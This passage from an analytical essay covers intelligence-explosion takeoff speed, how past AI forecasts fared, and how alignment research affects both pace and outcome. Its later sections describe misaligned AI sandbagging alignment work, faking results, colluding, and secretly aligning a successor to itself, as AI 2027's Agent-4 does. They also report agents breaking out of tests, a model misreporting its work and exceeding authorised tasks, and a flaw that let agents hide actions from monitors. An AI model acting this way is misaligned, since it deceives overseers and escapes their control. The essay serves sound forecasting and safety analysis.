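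A doubling takes about 7.3 improvements of 10%, so the expected wait for the first is 4.5/7.3 = 0.62 months, or 19 days. Each improvement raises the rate of discovery by a factor of 1.1^0.39 ≈ 1.038. The expected waits therefore shrink by a factor q = 1/1.038 ≈ 0.9635 each time, and together they come to

0.62/(1 − 0.9635) ≈ 17 months.

This is the average time until software quality becomes infinite in the model. It is close to the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculate for a tenfold speed-up, partly because they hold the pace constant within each doubling, while in this model it rises with every improvement.

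Each wait is random, with a standard deviation equal to its average. Since the waits are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total, as a fraction of its average, is

√((1 − q)/(1 + q)) ≈ 0.136.

Chance therefore spreads the date by about 14%, or 2.3 months. The 90% range is 13.4 to 21.0 months.

As in the earlier example with doublings, this percentage stays the same however close the explosion is, because each improvement speeds up everything that follows by the same factor. The remaining process is therefore a faster copy of the original. The standard deviation is about 1.6 months when an average of twelve months is left, and about four days when an average of one month is left.

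### How late an observer could notice

The same randomness makes acceleration hard to recognize. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it happens, knows the initial rate of discovery, and must decide whether discoveries arrive at a constant average rate or the rate rises by 3.8% after each one. The observer wants at most a 5% chance of error either way.

The two possibilities look almost identical early on, but the difference between their rates grows with each improvement, so the evidence from n improvements grows roughly as n³. The number of improvements needed to bring the chance of error below 5% approaches 3.19/ℓ^(2/3) when ℓ, the rise in the logarithm of the rate after each improvement, is very small. Here ℓ is 0.0372, which gives about 29. The exact number is 30, because the chance of error is 5.4% after 29 improvements and 4.5% after 30.

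Thirty improvements take 11.4 of the 17 months on average, leaving 5.6. By then discoveries arrive about three times as fast as at the start, and software is about 17 times better. The table shows how the results change with the size of the improvements.

| Each discovery improves software by | Average wait in months | Spread from chance | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Months left by then |
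|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 4% | 130 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 14% | 30 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 37% | 9 | 1.7 |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 25.2 | 65% | 5 | 0.3 |

Small steps therefore give an observer more warning. But Li and colleagues choose the size of the improvements freely and have no direct way to measure it, so nobody knows which row is closest to reality. The sizes would also vary in practice, which makes the date less predictable. One mix of many small improvements and a few larger ones, with the same average wait, raises the 14% to about 19%.

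Real observers would have a harder job because they see papers and product releases, not the dates of all useful discoveries, and they don't know the initial rate. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that an observer who doesn't know the rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. That would be about 48 in this example, with less than three months left on average. But real observers can also use information that the model leaves out, such as how much of the research AI does or how much computing power companies devote to it.

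### When e is close to zero

Values of e close to zero make the average wait infinite in the earlier illustration from Li and colleagues. If we ignore chance, the wait is about 1/(e × g), where g is the starting growth rate of 0.154 a month. This is 6.5/e months, which is 17 months at e = 0.39 and 541 years at e = 0.001.

Suppose a forecaster thinks e is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

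| e | Chance | Average wait in this range | Contribution to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 90% | 17 months | 15 months |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 9% | 14 years | 15 months |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.9% | 138 years | 15 months |

Each further row would be ten times less likely, but its wait would be ten times longer, so it would add another 15 months to the average. The rows never end, so the average is infinite. Li and colleagues prove that this happens for any distribution whose density doesn't fall to zero as e approaches zero from above.

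Ruling out tiny values of e makes the average finite but not very meaningful, because it depends on the cut-off. The average is 30 months if the forecaster excludes values below 0.01, and 45 months if the cut-off is 0.001. The median is 13 months in both cases, so forecasters should report medians and other quantiles.

A median also lets a forecaster include the possibility of no explosion. In the illustration from Li and colleagues, the median of 17 months covers only the 74% of cases with r above 1. Counting the other 26% as an infinite wait raises the median to about 27 months.

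### Ignorance and chance compared

In the example with 10% improvements, chance alone gives a 90% range whose upper end is about 1.6 times its lower end. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, and moving from the lowest to the highest shortens the average wait from about 32 months to about 7, a factor of more than four. If progress comes in small steps, most of the uncertainty about speed therefore comes from ignorance rather than chance, even before counting the disagreement about experiments.

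If each improvement doubles software quality, chance matters about as much as r. The 90% range is then roughly 10 to 32 months, which is nearly as wide as the gap between the times for r = 1.2 and r = 1.9. Studying how past gains were divided among individual discoveries would show which case is more realistic, but it wouldn't make future discoveries easier to predict.

AI companies could remove some of this uncertainty now by publishing how fast their models become more efficient and how they divide their research spending. Nobody can yet observe what happens when automated researchers vastly outnumber people while the stock of chips stays fixed, so that uncertainty will probably last until research is largely automated. Even if researchers learned r exactly, and progress came in steps of 10%, a government would still face a 90% range of more than seven months.

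## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Sceptics say that nobody has a forecasting record relevant to an intelligence explosion, while people who trust trends point to forecasts that came true. Forecasters have now made enough checkable predictions about AI to test both claims, although none of the predictions resolved so far was about an intelligence explosion.

### From dates to test scores

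The early record is poor. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s. More than a third were for a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts gave much the same dates as non-experts, and recent predictions were much like those that had already failed.

Predictions of test scores can be checked much sooner. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, organized a contest in which forecasters predicted AI scores a year ahead. They expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the best model scored 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the result was 67.5%. But they overestimated progress on recognizing images altered to fool the model. Lifland wrote in 2022 that he and the crowd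 had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, and moved his median date for AGI from 2060 to about 2050.

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors also predicted slower progress than occurred. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, who found that she came close on spending and the price of computing power. But she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%, which over five years compounds to a 240-fold gain instead of a fourfold one. She had relied mainly on a study of one fairly easy task, where researchers had already found the simplest improvements.

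### What experts and superforecasters expected

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on extinction risk with 80 experts, 89 superforecasters and 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

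The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored significantly higher than forecasters expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). The International Mathematical Olympiad was a bigger surprise. AI systems performed at the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

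Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. The other misses in the same direction make bad luck less likely, but they aren't independent evidence, since better language models caused all of them. The results are a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' predictions of how fast AI will improve. They are a much weaker reason to dismiss the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk, because someone can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right about how dangerous it is.

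Several years later, experts were still underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its LEAP panel of 339 experts roughly every month, and one survey asked about the hard problems in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a test based on programming competitions. When the test came out, the best model solved none of them without external tools. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was tested after the survey closed, and the institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

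### Test scores, money and public attention

People who follow AI closely did better at predicting AI's test scores for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 forecasters, whom the website AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The last column of the table shows the actual rise in scores divided by the rise they predicted.

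| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise ÷ predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
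| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the five tests on which the forecasters clearly expected higher scores than models achieved. Faulty questions may be part of the reason, although Epoch doubted that they had held scores down. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole test, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions.

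Forecasters underestimated revenue the most. The survey's starting figure was out of date; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects have erred in both directions. Revenue has grown faster than forecast. Forecasters also underestimated one official measure of danger, giving only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. The clearest overestimates are about how people respond to AI. In a 2021 blog post, Kokotajlo predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledges. In the same post, he expected AI to beat people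 at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in 2022.

Some forecasters have also expected AI's abilities to improve far faster than they did. *2025 in AI predictions* records Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. It also records a forecast giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) in 2025. Neither happened. A forecaster who moved every date earlier would have done well on most test scores but badly on predictions like these.

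### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, made enough numerical predictions for its writers to grade it as a whole. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published, and the writers expected AI company valuations to reach $500 billion two months later. OpenAI took six months, about a third of the predicted pace.

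Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the writers averaged within each category before combining the categories. Progress came out at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, depending on the kind of average, and they settled on roughly 65%. Without the categories, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%.

The choice of grade matters because the writers use it to predict dates. In the scenario, takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. Dividing by 0.84 would have put the end about a year earlier, in mid-2028. The writers also expect growth in chips and staff to slow, which moves the forecast based on 0.65 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

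Two of the component grades are hard to interpret. METR's time horizon rose 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the team originally published, which contained an error. The estimate of how much AI speeds up research on AI software scored only 17%. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. The low grade is therefore weak evidence of how quickly AI's help has grown since then.

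In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from dropping the predictions for mid-2025, including one that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85%. It had risen only to 74.5%. The largest remaining error was about public attention to AI, which hardly rose in the survey the team had chosen. A few readers and one of the forecasters argued over whether the prediction or the survey was wrong. The forecaster also suggested leaving the prediction out of the grade, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. The scenario's account of mid-2026 also did badly, since China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects as predicted.

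### How the forecasters changed their dates

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives both lead forecasters' median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in April 2026.

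| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland's forecasts for automated coding moved later and then earlier. In April 2025 he gave 2030 for a milestone slightly stronger than the automated coder. His median for the automated coder itself was 2032 in December 2025 and mid-2030 in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 over the same four months.

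In December, the forecast moved to later dates mostly because its makers rebuilt the model, not because of new evidence. They had unknowingly built the old model on the assumption that software doesn't get harder to improve. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The forecast moved later despite another change that pushed it earlier. Lifland told AXRP that the old model put the chance of the time horizon growing faster than exponentially at 45%, and that he now puts it at 90%.

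New evidence mattered more in the April update. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised measurements and results from newer models, which both pointed to a faster trend. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

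The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. It added two new ways to predict the automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding. Suppose AI makes coders u times as fast, and u − 1 doubles every D months. The time until u reaches a target U is then

D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo uses a current speed-up (u) of 2, a target of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for u − 1. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, reaching the target would take 44 months, until 2030.

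All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the output of a simple version before setting his speed-up figures. They admit they may have leaned unconsciously towards what they already believed.

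The forecasters still disagree. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI hadn't moved closer together, although Kokotajlo's was by then less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

In December 2025, Lifland's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085, so a two-year change in the median was small by comparison. But anyone who planned around the median alone would have had to change plans twice in a year.

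Future grades will also be harder to interpret. Since August the team has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments slow AI down, an automated coder that arrives later than predicted won't count against the forecast.

### Why Metaculus moved the other way

The median Metaculus forecast for the first weakly general AI moved later between 2025 and mid-2026, and stood at August 2028 in July 2026. Over about the same period, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index rose roughly in line with its recent trend.

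The tests that the AI has to pass may be part of the explanation. It must converse well enough to win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an old contest for chatbots, and it must resolve ambiguous pronouns. It must do well on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten copies of the exam. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. AI companies have little reason to attempt the game within that limit, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams. So someone could expect AI to transform research by 2028 and still doubt that any system will have passed all these tests by then.

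A median forecast can also move later just because time passes. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 29% chance each year that a system will pass, which makes the median wait about two years. If no system passes in the first year, the median wait is still about two years, so the predicted date moves a year later even though the forecaster's view of AI hasn't changed. A later median on Metaculus is therefore only weak evidence that progress has been slower than forecasters expected.

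The AI Futures Project's milestone, the automated coder, is more relevant to an intelligence explosion. But outsiders can't check whether a company could do without its human software engineers as easily as they can check whether an AI has explored 24 rooms.

### What success on test scores is worth

Forecasters who predict AI test scores well have shown that they can extend a trend for a year or two while people do most of the research. Two forecasters can expect the same scores and still disagree completely about what will happen once AI does the research. According to Epoch, Lifland and Erdil disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about what high scores imply about when AI will be able to replace people.

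The 2025 survey provides a direct test. Forecasters who expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. For anyone trying to decide which group is right, the rule is

new odds = old odds × P(results, if the first group is right)/P(results, if the second group is right).

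If both groups expected much the same results, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Suppose the year's results had a 60% chance under the first view and a 50% chance under the second. Someone who started at even odds would become only about 55% confident in the first view. Scores on the different tests also tend to rise together, so five good predictions are much weaker evidence than five independent ones.

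How much AI speeds up AI research is far better evidence about the feedback loop, and AI 2027 forecast it badly. The measurements are also poor, since many rely on people's judgement of their own gains. In September 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast, and in April 2026 they estimated four times. The first survey covered only the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, so the two aren't fully comparable. Taken literally, the figures mean that u − 1, the gain over working without AI, doubled every two months. Kokotajlo instead uses five months, partly because he defers to other researchers' impressions. The choice matters a great deal, since a doubling time of two months in his formula would put the arrival of the automated coder in spring 2027.

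A clearer test is due by early 2027, when Anthropic has said it expects extremely capable AI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this forecast will have clearly failed by the middle of that year. It also predicts that by early 2027 AI will make research engineering at leading companies about twice as fast, which is impressive but far short of replacing the researchers. If Anthropic is right, people who expect early automation will have been right about automation itself, and not just about test scores. That result still wouldn't test any forecast of what automated researchers do next.

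Forecasts of how an intelligence explosion would turn out have almost no record to draw on. One reader of the AI 2027 grades pointed out that the scenario's claims about whether its models are aligned can't be scored the same way as its predictions of revenue and test results, because researchers have no comparable measure of alignment.

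## Why the speed of alignment research affects both the pace and the outcome

Whether an intelligence explosion turns out well depends largely on whether people find a reliable way to align very capable AI before AI becomes too capable for them to stop. The speed of alignment research also affects how fast the explosion goes, because companies sometimes stop training a model they can't make safe, and an AI with goals of its own might avoid building a successor it can't control.

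### The least capable AI that could solve alignment

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a race between two kinds of AI. The first is "the dumbest AI that can solve the alignment problem", which might be no smarter than the best human researchers. A company could run millions of copies of it for what would amount to centuries of work, and a million top researchers would probably succeed in that time. The second is AI that can bring about the point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. If the first kind arrives before the second, it can solve the alignment problem for us.

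AI could reach the point of no return by becoming able to eliminate humanity immediately, or by controlling so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. Alexander thinks the easiest route is superhuman persuasion, which might not require AI to spread through the economy first. In an estimate he calls "hand-wavey", he gives a 25% chance that the point of no return comes less than three years after AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, 50% for less than ten years, and 75% for less than fifty.

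Alignment research could come too late if it is unusually hard for AI. The problem is partly philosophical, while companies train AI mostly on tasks with clear answers, plenty of data and commercial value. AI might therefore learn to automate the economy, or to destroy humanity, before it learns to do good alignment research. Alexander replies that companies already train AI to do machine-learning research, and some of that skill should carry over to alignment. Parts of alignment research, such as interpretability, also have fairly objective tests of success.

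A misaligned AI might also be able to do the research but sandbag, which means failing on purpose while pretending to try, because a real solution would let people replace its goals. But it needs alignment research too, or its successor may end up with goals that suit neither it nor people. Alexander argues that it would have to do the research well and give the company faked results, which is harder than doing bad work. Developers might catch it with lie detectors, or by promising one AI that copies of it will have a place in the future if it reveals what the others are hiding.

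That reply works only if people can tell good alignment research from a convincing imitation. AIs with similar goals might also do better if they all keep quiet than if they accept the developers' offer.

### The chance that alignment comes first

Let A be the median wait until AI solves alignment, and D the median wait until the point of no return. Suppose both waits are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so a wait of less than half the median is as likely as one of more than double. If σ_A and σ_D are the standard deviations of the two logarithms and ρ is the correlation between them, the logarithm of the ratio of the waits has standard deviation

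s = √(σ_A² + σ_D² − 2ρσ_Aσ_D),

and the chance that alignment comes first is

Φ[(ln D − ln A)/s],

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

As an invented example, take D = 24 months and A = 36 months, so that ln D − ln A = −0.405.

| Log standard deviation of each wait | 90% range for the alignment wait | Correlation | s | Chance that alignment comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
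| 0.5 | 16 to 82 months | 0 | 0.71 | 28% |
| 1.5 | 3 months to 35 years | 0 | 2.12 | 42% |
| 1.5 | 3 months to 35 years | 0.8 | 0.95 | 33% |

The medians are the same in every row, so a forecaster who moves from the first row to the second has only become less sure of both dates, and hasn't learned anything encouraging about alignment. Adding independent uncertainty moves the chance closer to one half, whether it starts above or below. If the two medians were swapped, the same move would lower the chance from 72% to 58%.

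An estimate near 50% may therefore reflect little more than ignorance. A very confident estimate needs more support. With the wide, independent ranges in the second row, a forecaster who is 95% sure that danger will arrive before alignment is solved has to think the median wait for alignment is about 33 times as long as the median wait for danger, such as 65 years compared with two. With the narrow ranges in the first row, it only has to be about three times as long.

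The formula also assumes that both events eventually happen. If there were a 20% chance that nobody ever solves alignment, the 42% would fall to 34%.

### Speed-ups that both kinds of research share

The two waits are probably correlated, because the same chips and the same AI systems speed up both kinds of research. Suppose automation makes everything v times as fast. Both waits shrink by a factor of v, and since

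ln(D/v) − ln(A/v) = ln D − ln A,

the chance that alignment comes first doesn't change. A tenfold speed-up would cut the medians to 2.4 and 3.6 months and leave the 28% where it was.

This limits what we can learn about the outcome from better forecasts of takeoff speed. In the third row of the table, uncertainty about a shared v could account for 80% of the variance in the logarithm of each wait, but that uncertainty would affect only the dates. Researchers who learned the returns to research exactly might predict the date of the explosion much better and still not know which side wins.

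*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to history. If every process sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner and the trajectory wouldn't change, but people don't speed up. If the technological and political changes of the past century had happened in ten years, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis.

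In the example, even a modest amount of slow human work can matter a lot. Suppose people need six of the 36 months to check the alignment results and can't go any faster. If everything else speeds up tenfold, alignment takes nine months and danger arrives in 2.4. With the narrow ranges, the chance that alignment comes first then drops from 28% to 3%.

Slow processes can also make alignment more likely to come first. If 12 of the 24 months before danger are the time AI needs to spread through the economy, and that can't go faster either, a tenfold speed-up of research leaves about 13 months until danger and under four until alignment, and the chance that alignment comes first rises to 97%. So it matters a lot whether the point of no return requires wide use of AI or only one very persuasive system in a laboratory.

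Companies can change the odds by moving effort between the two fields. In Li and colleagues' model of oversight research, the split of effort usually affects only the dates, not which field ends up ahead. But when each field has a fixed goal, changing the dates can change which one reaches its goal first. If extra staff and chips halved the alignment wait to 18 months, the chance that alignment comes first would rise from 28% to 66% with the narrow ranges, and from 42% to 55% with the wide, independent ones. Alexander estimates that the probability of catastrophe would be 20 percentage points lower with a really good alignment team that had plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre, rushed one.

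### When developers stop

Alignment research can also change the speed of an explosion, since a company may refuse to continue with a model it doesn't trust. OpenAI has done this several times. In July 2026 its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also reports that security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

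In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) explains in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised.

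GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of poor alignment holding up a model, since the two training pauses were mainly about security. But OpenAI cancelled only the product, and it plans to keep the base model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

The direct loss of time was small. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, so even a complete stop would have taken up only 7% of a year, and smaller-scale training continued throughout the August pause.

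Permanent safeguards may slow research more. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company that monitored all its automated researchers this way could run about 17% fewer of them on the same chips. Under the averaged estimates from Chan and colleagues, that would lengthen the wait for a tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 22. Research would still accelerate, because using a constant share of computing power for monitoring lowers the pace without changing the returns to research.

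Anthropic has announced a different kind of limit, a 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research on more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The wait would add only about 15% to the time between generations if a new one takes three months, but it would halve the pace if generations came every two weeks. A company that followed the rule could get through at most 26 generations a year, which rules out the runaway case in which the time between generations shrinks towards zero. But improvements that don't require training a new model wouldn't have to wait.

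Competition is the main reason to doubt that any of this will slow the field. If the leading company pauses and its rivals don't, the frontier is delayed by the length of the pause or of the company's lead, whichever is shorter. Dario Amodei says that the leading American AI companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A six-week pause could therefore delay the frontier by six weeks, but a company that stopped alone for two years would do little more than lose its lead.

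Anthropic's behaviour supports both sides. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its ability to control the model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough to continue. Then in November it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had forced it to. The same WPXI report cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year that included six weeks of no progress would still contain about 1.8 years of progress at the old pace.

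Companies also stop only for failures they notice. They catch a model that misreports its work clumsily but may miss one that hides its goals well, which is when stopping matters most. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified that.

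Good news about alignment can also make takeoff faster, because a company that trusts its AI can give it more of the research, check less of its work, and lift restrictions on it.

A pause can improve the outcome if alignment research continues while other AI research stops. Stopping all research delays both danger and alignment without changing which comes first. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new secure systems first, and Anthropic is using its six weeks to move technical staff onto safety projects, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In the invented example with narrow ranges, adding six weeks to the median wait for danger without lengthening the wait for alignment raises the chance that alignment comes first from 28% to 31%.

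After a tenfold speed-up of both fields, the same six weeks would raise it from 28% to 53%, because automated alignment researchers would get ten times as much done. A late pause therefore helps far more than an early one, provided that anyone is still willing and able to impose it. AI 2027 reflects doubts about that. In its better ending, the leading company slows down for a few months, which turns out to be enough. Lifland said on AXRP that he and his coauthors had tried to write an ending in which alignment needed much longer, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic.

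### When an AI can't align its successor

An AI that does AI research may face the same alignment problem as its developers. If it has goals of its own, a more capable successor with different goals threatens those goals. The AI might then deliberately work slowly or badly, which would slow takeoff without any person having decided to pause.

In AI 2027, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 does the leading company's research. It slows its work on capabilities a little to gain time, then aligns its successor, Agent-5, to itself instead of the company. Lifland told AXRP that Agent-4 doesn't try to escape because the leading companies own most of the chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind AIs still inside those companies. By staying, Agent-4 can use the company's chips and eventually influence the decisions of the company and the government. He thinks escape makes most sense for an AI that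 doesn't expect to be able to align its successor.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked why a problem that is hard for people should be easy for Agent-4. Lifland agreed that its difficulty for people suggests it would be hard for Agent-4 too, but guessed that Agent-4 would put at least a thousand times as much thought into the problem as people would, after adjusting for quality. Agent-4 might also have an easier task. People want to give an AI goals that training doesn't reliably produce, whereas Agent-4 may only need to reproduce the goals that a similar training process has already given it.

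Filan pointed out that copying goals doesn't always work. If Agent-4 wants power for itself and gives Agent-5 the equivalent goal, Agent-5 will want power for Agent-5. In the scenario, Agent-4 avoids this problem by making Agent-5 want to keep the world safe for Agent-4. Lifland put most weight on the extra effort.

If he is right, AI could solve alignment quickly and people could still lose, because the solution would serve the AI's goals. A in the formula therefore has to be the time until people have a method of aligning AI with their own goals. Alexander and AI 2027 both predict that a misaligned AI would do real alignment research in secret. Alexander thinks this deception would be difficult and that developers would have a fair chance of exposing it, but in the scenario's worse ending the company finds warning signs and carries on anyway.

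The hesitation may not slow takeoff much. Agent-4 has little room to hold back, and a company that saw its research stall could switch to another model or lose its lead to a rival. An AI with no preferences about its successors would have no reason to hesitate. But if an AI did hold back, outsiders could easily mistake the slowdown for ideas getting harder to find. Forecasters might then lower their estimates of r when they should be worrying about alignment.

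### Forecasts that leave this out

Most quantitative forecasts of takeoff speed include neither effect. The growth equation behind Chan and colleagues' estimates has no term for a developer that stops or an AI that holds back. The three main inputs to Davidson and Houlden's simulation don't include one either, nor do Tadepalli's six. The AI Futures Project now chooses to leave out deliberate slowdowns. Its results are useful to a government deciding whether to impose a pause, but they aren't a forecast of what will happen.

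Alexander assumes no international pause when he gives his dates, but on Astral Codex Ten he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed one before the point of no return, and thinks it could gain 20 to 50 years. If such a pause would begin after AI can do most knowledge work, and is equally likely whether AI develops quickly or slowly, his 50% chance of reaching the point of no return within ten years of that milestone would fall to 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. He expects pauses to be more likely when progress is slower, so the real drop would be smaller.

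However, he barely lowers his 20% estimate of the chance that AI eliminates humanity. Pauses are most likely in worlds that were already safer, and he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger.

Forecasters answering the Metaculus question about the time from weak AGI to superintelligence are predicting what will actually happen, so they should allow for pauses, but nobody can tell from the median how much they did.

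Lifland has tried a very simple model in which the chance of alignment depends on how well a company's leaders make decisions and how much computing power they devote to alignment. He told AXRP that a fuller version could simulate an AI's goals step by step, along with test results and the company's response. But he doubts it would be much use without a good way to estimate how likely a training process is to produce a misaligned AI. For AI 2027, the team mostly kept its initial view of alignment, and Lifland described himself as "generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well".

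## How fast AI could solve alignment

### OpenAI's four-year target

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led a new team called Superalignment, and the company promised the team 20% of its computing power. The plan, as AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes it, was to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he thought this was "pretty likely going to work".

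OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, when Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024. Leike said at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He moved to Anthropic, where he still works on automated alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem "to this day".

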